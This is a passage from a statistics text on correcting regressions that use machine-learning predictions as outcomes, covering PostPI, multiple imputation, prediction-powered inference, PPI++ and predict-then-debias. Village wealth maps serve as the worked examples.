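The penalty also carries the chance error of the labelled sample into the model. If ν and X have zero covariance among the training units, regressing Ŷ on X in those units gives the same slope as regressing Y on X. With 200 labelled villages, half of them with the project, that slope has a standard error of 2.8 points. A true effect of 5 points could easily appear as 8, and the penalty would then push the model's predictions toward an effect of 8. The usual standard error omits this training uncertainty. Sanford and colleagues found that omitting it greatly overstated precision, so the researcher needs the bootstrap that retrains the model.

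Training can also fail. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary gets no useful information if both models converge and the adversary's loss is convex in its own parameters and concave in the main model's. They acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet these conditions and describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy". In their income example, they had to increase the adversary's weight in the loss gradually. Sanford and colleagues report that the penalized estimate was closer to the truth than the standard one in most runs, but that in some runs the standard model or the hand labels alone did better. They suspect that adding the adversary makes the loss less smooth and so harder to minimize.

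Another drawback is that each regression needs its own model. A forest map trained for a study of property rights may still have errors related to household wealth, so a study of wealth would need a new model. The researcher needs the satellite data as well as the labels, and a model that learns by gradient descent, which excludes standard random forests. The models can be simple, however, and those in the roads experiments trained in seconds on an ordinary computer.

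A researcher whose labelled units represent the study population could skip the special training, measure the bias on those units and subtract it. This correction adds the sampling error of the estimated bias, so the main reason to also train a penalized model is to make the corrected estimate more precise. Gordon and colleagues recommend doing both, because training alone may not remove all the bias. In their gold-mining study, the interval from prediction-powered inference was 19% narrower with the penalized model's predictions than with the published forest-loss map.

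## Modelling the true outcome from the prediction

A researcher with a labelled sample can also use it to learn how true outcomes relate to predictions, then apply that relation to the unlabelled units. Siruo Wang, Tyler McCormick and Jeffrey Leek proposed such a correction in 2020, called post-prediction inference (PostPI). Salerno and colleagues explain that PostPI starts from the idea that a simple curve can often describe how predictions relate to true outcomes, even when the prediction model is complicated.

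### PostPI step by step

The bootstrap version works as follows:

1. In the labelled sample, fit a relation model, which gives the distribution of Y at each value of Ŷ. It might be a smooth curve plus random noise.
2. Draw unlabelled units at random with replacement, and simulate a true outcome for each from the relation model.
3. Regress the simulated outcomes on X, and record the slope and its standard error.
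4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and take the median slope as the estimate.
5. For the standard error, use either the standard deviation of the slopes or the median of the recorded standard errors.

For linear regression there is also a version without simulation. With γ₁ for the slope from regressing Y on Ŷ in the labelled sample, it is

PostPI slope = γ₁ · naive slope

The original evidence for PostPI included a simulation with 300 training, 300 labelled and 300 unlabelled observations. When the true effect was zero, PostPI gave false positives at the intended rate, unlike the naive regression. Motwani and Witten reproduced this result, but when they changed the sample sizes, PostPI also rejected the null too often. When the true effect was 1, its intervals contained that value too rarely, and coverage fell further as the samples grew.

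### Why the relation must not depend on the regressor

Motwani and Witten trace the failure to the relation model, which leaves out X. PostPI is consistent only if the relation model's residuals are uncorrelated with X. This holds, for example, if the prediction model is exactly E[Y | Z] and X is among its inputs, but then the naive slope is already correct.

The table shows 200 villages, half of them with a project, for which a map predicts a wealth of either 30 or 50.

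| | Predicted 30 | Predicted 50 | Average prediction | Average true wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 40 villages, true average 33 | 60 villages, true average 52 | 42 | 44.4 |
| No project | 60 villages, true average 28 | 40 villages, true average 47 | 38 | 35.6 |
| All villages | 100 villages, true average 30 | 100 villages, true average 50 | 40 | 40 |

Over all villages, the predictions are right on average, so the relation model leaves them unchanged. PostPI therefore estimates a difference of 4 points, the same as the naive regression, when the true difference is 8.8. Among villages with the same prediction, those with the project are 5 points wealthier, but a model of Y given only Ŷ misses this gap because it averages over villages with and without the project.

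Pure shrinkage has the same result. PostPI assumes that villages with the same prediction have the same average wealth, with or without the project. Linear calibration instead assumes non-differential error, under which the naive slope is k · β and PostPI gives γ₁ · k · β, which is β times the squared correlation between Y and Ŷ. For a map with an R² of 0.75 that predicts E[Y | Z], γ₁ is 1, so PostPI leaves the estimate of a 5-point effect at 3.75. If linear calibration had first raised the estimate to 5, PostPI would return it to 3.75.

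PostPI helps when a model's predictions are wrong only in scale. If X is among the model's inputs and every predicted difference is half the true difference, γ₁ is 2 and the correction is exact.

### The moment-based extension

McCormick and Leek were also among the researchers who later repaired the method. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference*, add the term that PostPI leaves out. With η for the residual Y − γ₀ − γ₁Ŷ, the new estimate for a single regressor is approximately

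γ₁ · (naive slope, unlabelled sample) + (slope of η on X, labelled sample)

In the table, project villages are on average 2.4 points wealthier than the relation model predicts, and the other villages are 2.4 points poorer. Adding the difference of 4.8 to PostPI's estimate of 4 gives the correct 8.8. Prediction-powered inference uses a similar correction but fixes γ₁ at 1, so it needs no relation model.

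The extension also repairs the standard error. PostPI's formula divides both sources of variance by the number of unlabelled units N, as though the researcher had estimated the relation from N labels. The extension divides the variance of η by the number of labels n. With σ_p² for the variance of Ŷ that X does not explain and σ_η² for the variance of η, the two standard errors are approximately

PostPI: √[ (γ₁²σ_p² + σ_η²) / (N · Var(X)) ]

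extension: √[ (γ₁²σ_p² / N + σ_η² / n) / Var(X) ]

Suppose the map covers 10,000 villages, 200 other villages have labels, σ_p² is 300 and σ_η² is 100. PostPI gives a standard error of 0.4, and the extension gives 1.5. A regression on the 200 labels alone would give 2.8. The PostPI and extension formulas agree when n equals N, which helps explain why the original simulation did not reveal the problem.

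Salerno and colleagues tested the extension in three simulations with 500 labels each. The first two used a flexible additive model that captured the relation between outcome and regressor well, and the third used a random forest that did not. The table shows results for a true coefficient of 1.

| Simulation | Coverage, PostPI | Coverage, extension | Extension's interval width relative to labels alone |
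|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, 500 unlabelled | 95% | 97% | 1.06 |
| Good model, 1,000 unlabelled | 91% | 96% | 0.81 |
| Poor model, 1,000 unlabelled | 18% | 97% | 1.91 |

When the true coefficient was zero, coverage in the third simulation rose from 15% to 92%. The extension therefore largely restores valid intervals, but in two of the three simulations, ignoring the predictions would have produced narrower intervals.

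PostPI can also bias an estimate that was correct. In the first simulation, the naive slope averaged 1.01 and the PostPI slope 1.14. The additive model included X as an input and estimated the effect of X correctly, but multiplying the prediction by γ₁ rescaled that effect too.

### Multiple imputation

Statisticians had a method for this problem long before PostPI. If true outcomes are missing for the unlabelled units, the researcher can fill them in several times and see how much the answer varies. According to *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019), economists were probably the first to use multiple imputation, as this method is known, to correct measurement error. For a predicted outcome it has four steps:

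1. In the labelled sample, regress Y on both Ŷ and X: Y = δ + γŶ + ψX + e.
2. Draw K sets of values for δ, γ, ψ and the variance of e from their estimated distributions, which reflects the uncertainty from having few labels.
3. For each set, fill in every missing outcome with δ + γŶ + ψX plus a random residual.
4. Regress each of the K completed outcomes on X.

Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combine the results. The estimate is the average of the K slopes, and its variance is

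(average squared standard error) + (1 + 1/K) · (variance of the K slopes)

Suppose five imputations give slopes of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, each with a standard error of 1.3. The combined slope is 5, and its standard error is √(1.69 + 1.2 × 0.625), or 1.56, compared with 1.3 from a single imputation.

X has to be in step 1 because the expected slope from step 4 is

γ · naive slope + ψ

In the table of 200 villages, wealth rises by 0.95 points for each predicted point within each group, and ψ is 5. The estimate is therefore 0.95 × 4 + 5 = 8.8, the correct value. If step 1 omits X, it becomes the same as PostPI's relation model, and the estimate is again 4 no matter how many imputations the researcher draws.

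If the labels are a random sample, the formula gives the right linear slope even when the true relation between Y and Ŷ is curved. Leaving out a term that the main regression contains does more damage. For example, if a researcher asks whether a project helps rural villages more than urban ones but imputes wealth without the interaction between the project and rural location, the imputed data will understate the difference.

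When the labels come from another region, ψ also carries part of that region's effect into the study. If the error is pure shrinkage and R² is 0.75, the estimate is roughly 75% the effect in the study region and 25% the effect in the labelled region. At an R² of 0.15, as in the earlier panel example, 85% of it would come from the labelled region. If the labelled data do not record X, the researcher has to leave X out of the model. Rambachan and colleagues point out that multiple imputation then estimates the same quantity as the naive method, even if the imputation model is correctly specified.

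### Tests on satellite predictions

Proctor, Carleton and Sum ran the largest test of multiple imputation on satellite predictions in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables* (2026, first circulated in 2023). They used real prediction errors from one-kilometre squares across the United States. Each square had a measured and a predicted value for forest cover, population density, night lights, income, elevation and road length. Adding temperature and rainfall gave 42 ordered pairs of variables for regressions, and 40 of these pairs had a significant relationship in the measured data.

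They resampled 40,000 squares 100 times, treating 12,000 in each sample as labelled and hiding the measured outcomes of the rest. The benchmark was the slope from the hidden outcomes. For predictions used as the outcome, the results were:

| | Naive regression | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Median bias of the coefficient | 10% | 2% |
| Estimates off by more than 25% | 29% | 6% |
| Standard error compared with measured outcomes | 12% too small (median) | 9% larger (average) |
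| 95% intervals containing the benchmark | under 25% | over 90% |
| Power to detect a relationship | 98% | 97% |

The coverage figure overstates how well both methods perform, because the benchmark comes from the same squares as the estimate and shares their sampling error. The gain in precision from multiple imputation is clearer. Its standard error was 9% larger than the benchmark's, while a regression on the 12,000 labels alone would have had a standard error about 50% larger.

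In these data, an error model with differential error and no shrinkage accounted for 90% of the bias. The slope of predicted on measured values ranged from 0.47 for income to 0.9 for forest cover, but shrinkage explained very little of why some coefficients were more biased than others. Rescaling the predictions to correct for shrinkage would therefore have left most of the bias in place.

Multiple imputation performed worse with fewer or more distant labels. With 180 labels its median bias was 13%, and it beat the naive regression only with more than roughly 500. To test distance, Proctor and colleagues divided the country into a checkerboard and took labels only from squares of one colour. Multiple imputation stopped helping once the squares were wider than about 200 kilometres. Leaving the labelled places out of the final regression cut the bias by a third to a half but reduced precision.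 Random noise in the labels widened the intervals but did not bias the coefficient.

### Three reanalysed policy studies

Proctor and colleagues also applied the method to published panel studies. A labelled sample rarely covers every place, so it cannot be used to estimate a fixed effect for each one. They therefore subtracted the fixed effects from all variables before imputing. The table shows estimates from the three studies with a predicted outcome, with standard errors in brackets.

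| Policy and outcome | Naive | Multiple imputation | Better-measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions trading, fine-particle pollution | −0.52 (0.18) | −0.82 (0.22) | −1.03 (0.27) |
| Brazilian deforestation blacklist, forest loss | −0.50 (0.11) | −0.42 (0.39) | −0.40 (0.10) |
| Electricity grid in Uganda, household wealth | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.17) | not available |

In the pollution study, correcting with labels from 30% of counties removed about 60% of the bias. But the corrected standard error is smaller than the one from monitors in every county, which is suspicious because the corrected estimate uses less information. This may be because imputation draws each residual independently, even though pollution readings from the same county are correlated.

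The naive Brazilian estimate relied on a government monitoring system that misses clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Landholders in blacklisted areas responded by cutting smaller patches, so the policy changed the measurement error. Correcting the estimate with labels from 30% of a finer satellite map, which serves as the benchmark, removed 83% of the bias. However, the standard error nearly quadrupled, and the corrected effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.

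The Ugandan correction is the least reliable. It used 964 surveyed clusters, where the slope of predicted on surveyed wealth was only 0.56, even though Ratledge and colleagues had trained their model with a penalty against shrinkage. After allowing for shrinkage, predictions were also 0.27 units too low in electrified places. If both figures applied to the study, the naive estimate of 0.225 would equal 0.56β − 0.27, which implies an effect of 0.88, more than twice the corrected 0.41. The same calculation for US pollution gives a naive estimate of −0.58, close to the actual −0.52. The Ugandan figures probably disagree because the surveys did not revisit the same places. Proctor and colleagues could therefore measure errors only across places, while the grid study depends on changes within them.

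### Imputed consumption in poverty maps

Development economists imputed welfare long before they used satellite images. Censuses in most developing countries do not record income or spending, so the World Bank invested in a method, described by Tarozzi and Deaton (2009), in which researchers fit an imputation rule in a household survey and apply it to the census to estimate poverty in small areas. They add random residuals to each household's predicted consumption because a poverty rate depends on the spread of consumption as well as its average. If consumption is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, 16% of households fall below a poverty line of 60. Predictions with the same mean but half the variance would put 8% below it.

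In *Imputed Welfare Estimates in Regression Analysis* (2005), Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw, who invented the method, argue that using imputed welfare from these maps as the dependent variable in a regression gives essentially the same aggregate relationships as using actual welfare. They also tried ways to adjust the standard errors for imputation, using data from Ecuador.

This seems to conflict with Crossley and colleagues' finding that adding random residuals leaves the coefficient attenuated. The two results are compatible if the census variables capture whatever links welfare to the regressor. That assumption may be reasonable for lasting differences between districts, such as schooling or housing. But if a cash transfer let families eat better without changing anything the census measures, their imputed consumption would stay the same and the regression would show no effect.

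## Prediction-powered inference

The methods in the previous section need a model of how true outcomes relate to predictions. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does without one. The researcher runs the naive regression, measures its bias on labelled units and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name and derived versions for means, medians and the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions. For a linear regression there are three steps:

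1. Regress Ŷ on X in the unlabelled sample.
2. Regress the prediction error ν on X in the labelled sample.
3. Subtract the slope for ν from the slope for Ŷ.

PPI slope = (slope of Ŷ on X, unlabelled) − (slope of ν on X, labelled)

With the averages from the previous section's table of 200 villages, this gives 4 − (−4.8) = 8.8, the true difference.

With several regressors, the researcher subtracts the coefficients one by one. Both regressions need the same controls and fixed effects. The standard error combines the standard errors of the two regressions, which come from separate samples:

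SE of PPI slope = √[ (SE of slope for Ŷ)² + (SE of slope for ν)² ]

Suppose a map predicts wealth in 10,000 unsurveyed villages, and surveyors have measured it in 200 others. Half the villages in each sample have a project that raises wealth by 5 points. The naive slope is 3.75, with a standard error of 0.35, and the slope for ν is −1.25, with a standard error of 1.41. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives a PPI estimate of 5, with a standard error of 1.46 and a 95% interval from 2.1 to 7.9. If the estimate of 5 came from the 200 surveyed villages alone, the interval would run from −0.5 to 10.5.

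### Why the correction works with any model

The proof uses the bias formula from earlier sections. As the unlabelled sample grows, the slope for Ŷ converges to

β + Cov(X, ν) / Var(X)

As the labelled sample grows, the slope for ν converges to

Cov(X, ν) / Var(X)

Subtracting the slope for the error ν from the slope for Ŷ gives β. The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so PPI corrects shrinkage, errors that differ between equally wealthy villages, and any mixture of the two. A poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For example, if the model returns random numbers, the slope for Ŷ is about zero. The error is then a random number minus Y, so its slope is about −β, and the difference between the two slopes is still about β.

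The two covariance terms must be equal, which requires two conditions. The labelled units must be a random sample of the study population, because a researcher who labels only villages near roads measures the bias only near roads. The model must also not have trained on the labelled units (see the discussion of cross-fitting). Song and colleagues add that, in practice, the regressors and all the model's inputs must be available for every unit.

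The three steps also apply to a linear regression with a yes-or-no outcome, whether Ŷ is a label or a probability. For a logit, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the equation that defines the coefficients. With F for the probability that the logit assigns to a unit, the corrected equation is

(1/N) Σ_unlabelled x · (F − Ŷ) + (1/n) Σ_labelled x · ν = 0

A naive logit sets only the first sum to zero. In an earlier example, true shares of 1% and 2% became labelled shares of 10.8% and 11.6%, and the logit coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.08. Subtracting the average error in each group, 9.8 and 9.6 percentage points, restores the true shares and the coefficient of 0.70. Unlike the likelihood methods for misclassified outcomes, this correction doesn't require the researcher to model what determines the error rates.

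### An adjustment to the labelled-only estimate

A least-squares slope is linear in the outcome, so in the labelled sample the slope for ν equals the slope for Ŷ minus the slope for Y. Substituting this into the PPI formula gives

PPI slope = slope of Y (labelled) + [ slope of Ŷ (unlabelled) − slope of Ŷ (labelled) ]

The first term is the estimate from the labels alone. The bracket compares the same regression in two samples from the same population, so it differs from zero only by chance and measures how unusual the labelled sample is. Suppose the surveyed villages with the project happen to be rich, and the labels alone give a slope of 8 when the truth is 5. The map also shows these villages as rich, so the slope for Ŷ is 6 in the labelled sample but 3.75 in the much larger unlabelled one. The adjustment is 3.75 − 6 = −2.25, and the PPI estimate is 8 − 2.25 = 5.75.

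This form also leads to the variance. Let e_Y and e_Ŷ be the parts of Y and Ŷ that X does not explain, and let x be X minus its mean. Each unit contributes x · e_Y to the error in the slope for Y and x · e_Ŷ to the error in the slope for Ŷ. In large samples,

PPI slope − β ≈ [ (1/n) Σ_labelled x · (e_Y − e_Ŷ) + (1/N) Σ_unlabelled x · e_Ŷ ] / Var(X)

The sums cover different units, so their variances add. If the spread of the residuals does not depend on X,

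Var(PPI slope) = [ Var(e_Y − e_Ŷ) / n + Var(e_Ŷ) / N ] / Var(X)

With the labels alone, the variance of the estimated coefficient is Var(e_Y) / (n · Var(X)). In the village example, Var(e_Y) is 400, Var(e_Ŷ) is 300 and Var(e_Y − e_Ŷ) is 100. Prediction-powered inference reduces the numerator over n from 400 to 100 and adds a term that is small because N is large. The variance falls from 8 to 2.12. To get the same variance from labels alone, surveyors would have to visit about 755 villages instead of 200.

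### Income and age in census data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Californian census data for 378,817 people. They regressed yearly income on age and sex, using predictions from boosted trees trained on the previous year's data. They treated a random sample as labelled and hid everyone else's income. To make the test harder, they drew the unlabelled sample so that women were four times as likely as men to be included, and reweighted the labelled people to match.

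They then counted how many labels a researcher would need to show that income rises by more than 800 dollars with each year of age. PPI needed 177 labels, and a regression on the labels alone needed 282. The confidence interval from the naive regression did not contain the true coefficient. The naive intervals also missed the true value in the five other analyses in the table.

| Finding to establish | Labels with PPI | Labels alone | Reduction |
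|---|---|---|---|
| Protein modifications are more common in disordered regions | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| More than 20% of galaxies are spirals | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| The Amazon lost forest between 2000 and 2015 | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Income rises by over 800 dollars per year of age | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| A logit coefficient of private health insurance on income exceeds a set value | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
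| Median gene expression exceeds a set value | 764 | 900 | 15% |

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed by a useful but limited amount. Even with predictions for hundreds of thousands of people, the income regression needed more than half as many labels as it would have without them.

### When PPI is less precise than the labels alone

Subtracting a noisy estimate of the bias can cost more precision than the predictions add. Comparing the two variance formulas shows that PPI is more precise than the labels alone only if

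Cov(e_Y, e_Ŷ) / Var(e_Ŷ) > ½ · (1 + n/N)

The left side is the slope from regressing Y on Ŷ among units with the same X. Song and colleagues give the equivalent comparison for estimating a mean. Gronsbell and colleagues prove a general condition for a version of PPI that averages the predictions over both labelled and unlabelled units. For a single slope with constant residual variance and no bias in the naive slope, their condition is that the left side exceeds ½.

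A wealth map trained to minimize squared error usually passes this test, because the slope of Y on Ŷ is close to 1. A classifier for a rare outcome can fail it. Suppose 1% of plots were cleared and the classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%. Almost all its positive predictions are then wrong, so the slope of Y on Ŷ is only 0.08. The prediction errors have a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the outcome. Even with unlimited unlabelled plots, the PPI estimate has a standard error three times that of an estimate from the labels alone.

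A small unlabelled sample causes the same problem. If n equals N, PPI is more precise than the labels alone only when the slope of Y on Ŷ exceeds 1. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) divided 1,596 field-checked plots from a study of Amazon deforestation into labelled and unlabelled sets. When most plots were labelled, the labels alone gave narrower intervals than PPI.

### Weighting the predictions

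PPI++ solves this problem by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ:

slope of Y (labelled) + λ · [ slope of Ŷ (unlabelled) − slope of Ŷ (labelled) ]

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 the researcher ignores the predictions. The bracket converges to zero, so every fixed λ gives a consistent estimate, and the researcher can choose the most precise one. The variance is

[ Var(e_Y) − 2λ · Cov(e_Y, e_Ŷ) + λ² · (1 + n/N) · Var(e_Ŷ) ] / (n · Var(X))

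Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(e_Y, e_Ŷ) / [ (1 + n/N) · Var(e_Ŷ) ]

This is the slope of Y on Ŷ among units with the same X, reduced slightly if the unlabelled sample is small. Putting λ* back into the variance and dividing by the variance from the labels alone leaves

variance relative to labels alone = 1 − ρ² · N / (N + n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the contributions of Y and Ŷ to the coefficient, x · e_Y and x · e_Ŷ. If the residuals have constant variance, ρ equals the correlation between Y and Ŷ among units with the same X. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so in large samples the estimate with the best weight is never less precise than the estimate from the labels alone.

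The next table applies these formulas to examples from this and earlier sections, assuming unlimited unlabelled units. The last two columns give the variance relative to using the labels alone.

| Predictions | ρ² | Best λ | PPI (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth map with shrinkage | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same map after linear calibration | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Wealth changes, predictions as spread out as the truth | 0.15 | 0.39 | 1.23 | 0.85 |
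| Rare clearing, error rates of 10% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 9.1 | 0.93 |

The first two rows show that a researcher with labels doesn't need to undo the shrinkage in a map's predictions before using PPI. Stretching them makes PPI with λ = 1 less precise, and applying the best weight just shrinks them again.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic simulated predictions by adding noise to the true outcomes. PPI++ performed like PPI when there was little noise, like using the labels alone when there was a lot, and clearly better than both in between. In the census regression of income on age and sex, tuning made no visible difference. The formula implies this for a model that minimizes squared error and has age and sex among its inputs, because the best weight is then close to 1.

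With several regressors, PPI++ by default uses one weight for all coefficients, chosen to minimize the sum of their variances. That sum depends on the units of the regressors, so a control variable can determine the weight. A researcher interested in one coefficient should instead choose the weight that minimizes that coefficient's variance. Gronsbell and colleagues describe later variants that use a separate weight for each coefficient or a full matrix of weights.

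PPI++ also made nonlinear regressions practical. The original method for a logit tested every point on a grid of possible coefficients, which is hardly feasible with more than two or three regressors. PPI++ finds the estimate by ordinary optimization and computes a confidence interval using the normal approximation.

### The limit on the gain

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled units and 50,000 unlabelled ones, and ρ² is 0.6. The variance ratio is 1 − 0.6 × 50,000/51,000 = 0.41. The estimate is as precise as one from about 2,430 labels, and its standard error is 36% smaller than with the 1,000 labels alone.

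As N grows, the ratio approaches 1 − ρ², so the predictions can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). In this example the limit is 2,500 effective labels, and the 50,000 predictions provide nearly all of that gain. The table shows how many labels would give the same precision as 1,000 labels combined with predictions.

| ρ² | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 50,000 | Unlimited N |
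|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,081 | 1,158 | 1,172 | 1,176 |
| 0.60 | 1,429 | 2,200 | 2,429 | 2,500 |
| 0.75 | 1,600 | 3,143 | 3,778 | 4,000 |
| 0.90 | 1,818 | 5,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The limit exists because only labelled units contain information about the prediction error. Even if a map of predictions covers a whole continent, the researcher still has to estimate how that error relates to X from the n labelled units.

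A map's published R² can greatly overstate the gain. With constant residual variance, ρ² is the share of the variation in Y that the predictions explain among units with the same X, controls and fixed effects. The map in an earlier example explained 76% of the variation in wealth overall but only 15% of the changes within villages. In a panel regression with village fixed effects, it would increase the effective number of labels by at most 18%, rather than the fourfold increase implied by the overall figure. An aid study like that of Antar and colleagues would therefore gain little from a map of this kind, even with a large set of repeated surveys.

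In the income regression, the fall from 282 to 177 labels implies a ρ² of roughly 0.37. The unlabelled sample was already so large that more predictions would hardly have helped. A better prediction model or inputs that explain income differences among people of the same age and sex could have raised ρ².

Linear calibration does not have this limit, because it assumes that the error is non-differential. When the naive slope from predictions for 10,000 villages is 3.75 and k is estimated at 0.75 with a standard error of 0.03, the calibrated slope has a standard error of about 0.5. PPI avoids the assumption, but with 200 labels its standard error is 1.46, which makes its interval almost three times as wide. A researcher who has the labels can compute both estimates. A large difference between them is evidence against the assumption, but a small difference is weak support for it when the PPI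 interval is wide.

### Predict-then-debias

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* develops predict-then-debias, a version that corrects the coefficients directly. It works with almost any estimator that standard software can compute, including least squares, logit and quantile regression. The researcher runs the chosen regression three times, with Y in the labelled sample, with Ŷ in the labelled sample and with Ŷ in the unlabelled sample, and combines the coefficients as in the weighted formula above. The method can also handle predicted regressors.

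A bootstrap provides the confidence interval:

1. Draw units with replacement from the labelled and unlabelled samples together.
2. Run the three regressions on the drawn units and record the coefficients.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Choose the weights, for example from the covariances between the recorded coefficients.
5. Combine the coefficients from each repetition using these weights, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

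The prediction model stays fixed throughout, so the researcher needs only its predictions. A faster version for very large data sets avoids repeating the big regression in every draw.

The weights can form a full matrix, which lets the adjustment for one coefficient draw on the others. Ten coefficients then require 100 weights, whose estimates can be unstable in small samples. The paper therefore also gives a version with one weight per coefficient.

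For a linear regression with λ = 1, predict-then-debias is the same as the three steps at the start of this section. But the general form of PPI, and PPI++ as its paper defines it, correct the loss function that the regression minimizes. Correcting the loss function can give different precision from predict-then-debias, even for a linear regression.

The two corrections differ when a map is 10 points too high in every village. Half of all villages have the project, but by chance 54% of the labelled ones do. Predict-then-debias regresses ν on X with an intercept, which absorbs the constant error. The loss-based correction compares the labelled average of x · ν with the mix of villages in the unlabelled sample, so the constant error and the unequal shares shift the slope by 1.6 points. The shift averages out over repeated samples, but with 200 labels it adds as much noise as random errors of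 10 points in individual villages. Correcting the coefficients is therefore safer when a map has a large average error.

Neither approach is always more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* gives examples in which PPI++ has the smaller variance and others in which predict-then-debias does. Gronsbell and colleagues prove that correcting the coefficients is at least as precise if the regression has the right form for both Y and Ŷ, which for a linear regression means that the mean of each is a linear function of the regressors.

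### Earlier versions of the same estimator

Statisticians had used this kind of correction for decades before it was named PPI. For a mean, PPI is the difference estimator from survey sampling, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. This estimator takes the average of a proxy measurement over the whole population and adds the average difference between the true and proxy measurements in a sample. PPI++ for a mean is equivalent to another survey method, the generalized regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

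James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao described a much wider class of estimators in 1994, for regressions in which some variables are missing for part of the sample. Let R be 1 for labelled units and 0 for the others, and let π be the share of units with labels. With s(Y) for a unit's contribution to the coefficient, the estimators in this class average

(R/π) · s(Y) + (1 − R/π) · h(Ŷ, X)

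over all units. The factor 1 − R/π averages zero when the labels are random, so the researcher can choose any function h without causing bias. The most precise choice is the expected value of s(Y) given Ŷ and X. Gronsbell and colleagues show that PPI belongs to this class and that its h is simply the contribution calculated with Ŷ in place of Y, which is generally not the best choice.

This result suggests a way to improve on a single weight when the relation between Y and Ŷ is curved or differs between groups. The researcher can use the labelled units to predict Y from Ŷ and X, then apply PPI to the new predictions. The first step resembles the imputation model from the previous section, but PPI still corrects the estimate if that model is wrong. The procedure requires cross-fitting because both steps use the same labels.

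Predict-then-debias goes back to a 2000 paper by Yi-Hau Chen and Hung Chen on studies with a cheap measurement for everyone and an accurate one for a subsample. In *An approach for reliably leveraging machine learning predictions in subsequent statistical analyses*, Kluger (2026) credits them with the approach and notes that it still has no consistent name. Gronsbell and colleagues trace related ideas to 1962 work in economics on estimating several regressions together. They also show that if the residuals of Y and Ŷ are jointly normal with constant variances, the Chen and Chen estimator is as precise in large samples as the maximum-likelihood estimator, so no alternative that uses the same data and assumptions can improve on it.

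PPI, introduced in 2023, differs from the older methods mainly in its setting. Those methods often dealt with a second laboratory test or a short questionnaire, while PPI lets a researcher use predictions from a large model trained elsewhere without knowing how the model works.

### The cost of estimating the weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This guarantee is asymptotic in the number of labels. The researcher has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and the error in that estimate adds variance.

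Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly for estimating a mean with unlimited unlabelled data. If Y and Ŷ are jointly normal, the variance relative to the labels alone is

1 + 1/(n − 1) − ρ² · (n − 2)/(n − 1)

PPI++ therefore helps only if the correlation between Y and Ŷ exceeds 1/√(n − 2) in absolute value.

| Labels | Correlation needed | Correlation needed with cross-fitting | Extra variance if predictions are useless |
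|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.5% |

Most useful models meet these thresholds easily, and the penalty for missing them is small. But real data can require more labels than the normal formula implies. For protein data with a correlation of 0.81, the formula implies that four labels are enough, but Mani and colleagues found that PPI++ needed about 10, or 20 with cross-fitting, to improve on using the labels alone.

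The confidence intervals are a more serious problem in small samples. The usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as known. Because λ was chosen to minimize the estimated variance, the formula always gives a smaller variance than it does for the labels alone, even when the actual variance is larger. In the protein data with 20 labels, the intervals contained the true mean only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Estimating λ from the same labels also introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

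Cross-fitting λ removes this bias. The researcher divides the labels in half, estimates λ on each half, uses it to compute the estimate on the other half, and averages the two results. In the protein data, this raised coverage to the level obtained with the labels alone. But λ is noisier when estimated on half the labels, and PPI++ without cross-fitting tended to have smaller total error.

Researchers can also fix λ before looking at the labels. If tests elsewhere show that the slope of Y on Ŷ is close to 1 among comparable places, a researcher with 30 surveyed villages can set λ to 1. The estimate remains consistent even if this guess is wrong, and the standard error doesn't have to account for the estimation of λ.

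Mani and colleagues argue that the same trade-off applies to regression coefficients, because PPI++ reduces the variance of an average there too, but they do not derive the thresholds. The total number of labels may be misleading in a regression. If only ten of 200 surveyed villages have the project, those ten largely determine both the slope and the best weight for it, so the researcher should treat the sample as small.

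### Software

The Python package ppi_py implements PPI and PPI++, and the R package ipd covers inference with predicted data. Predict-then-debias needs only a standard regression command and a bootstrap loop. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides the R package pppower for planning a study before collecting labels. Planning mainly requires a guess at ρ², and a small pilot sample with the study's controls and fixed effects gives a better guess than the map's published accuracy.

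## Which units to label, and how many

A researcher can use labelled units to test a map for bias or to correct the bias with prediction-powered inference (PPI). The test can take far more labels than the correction. In the village example, where a project raises wealth by 5 points, detecting the map's bias takes about 2,000 surveyed villages, while detecting the project's effect with PPI takes about 130.

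### The smallest bias a labelled sample can detect

The minimum detectable bias is the smallest bias that the regression of ν on X would find significant, at the 5% level, in 80% of samples. It equals about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% power:

minimum detectable bias ≈ 2.8 · √[ Var(u) / (n · Var(X)) ]

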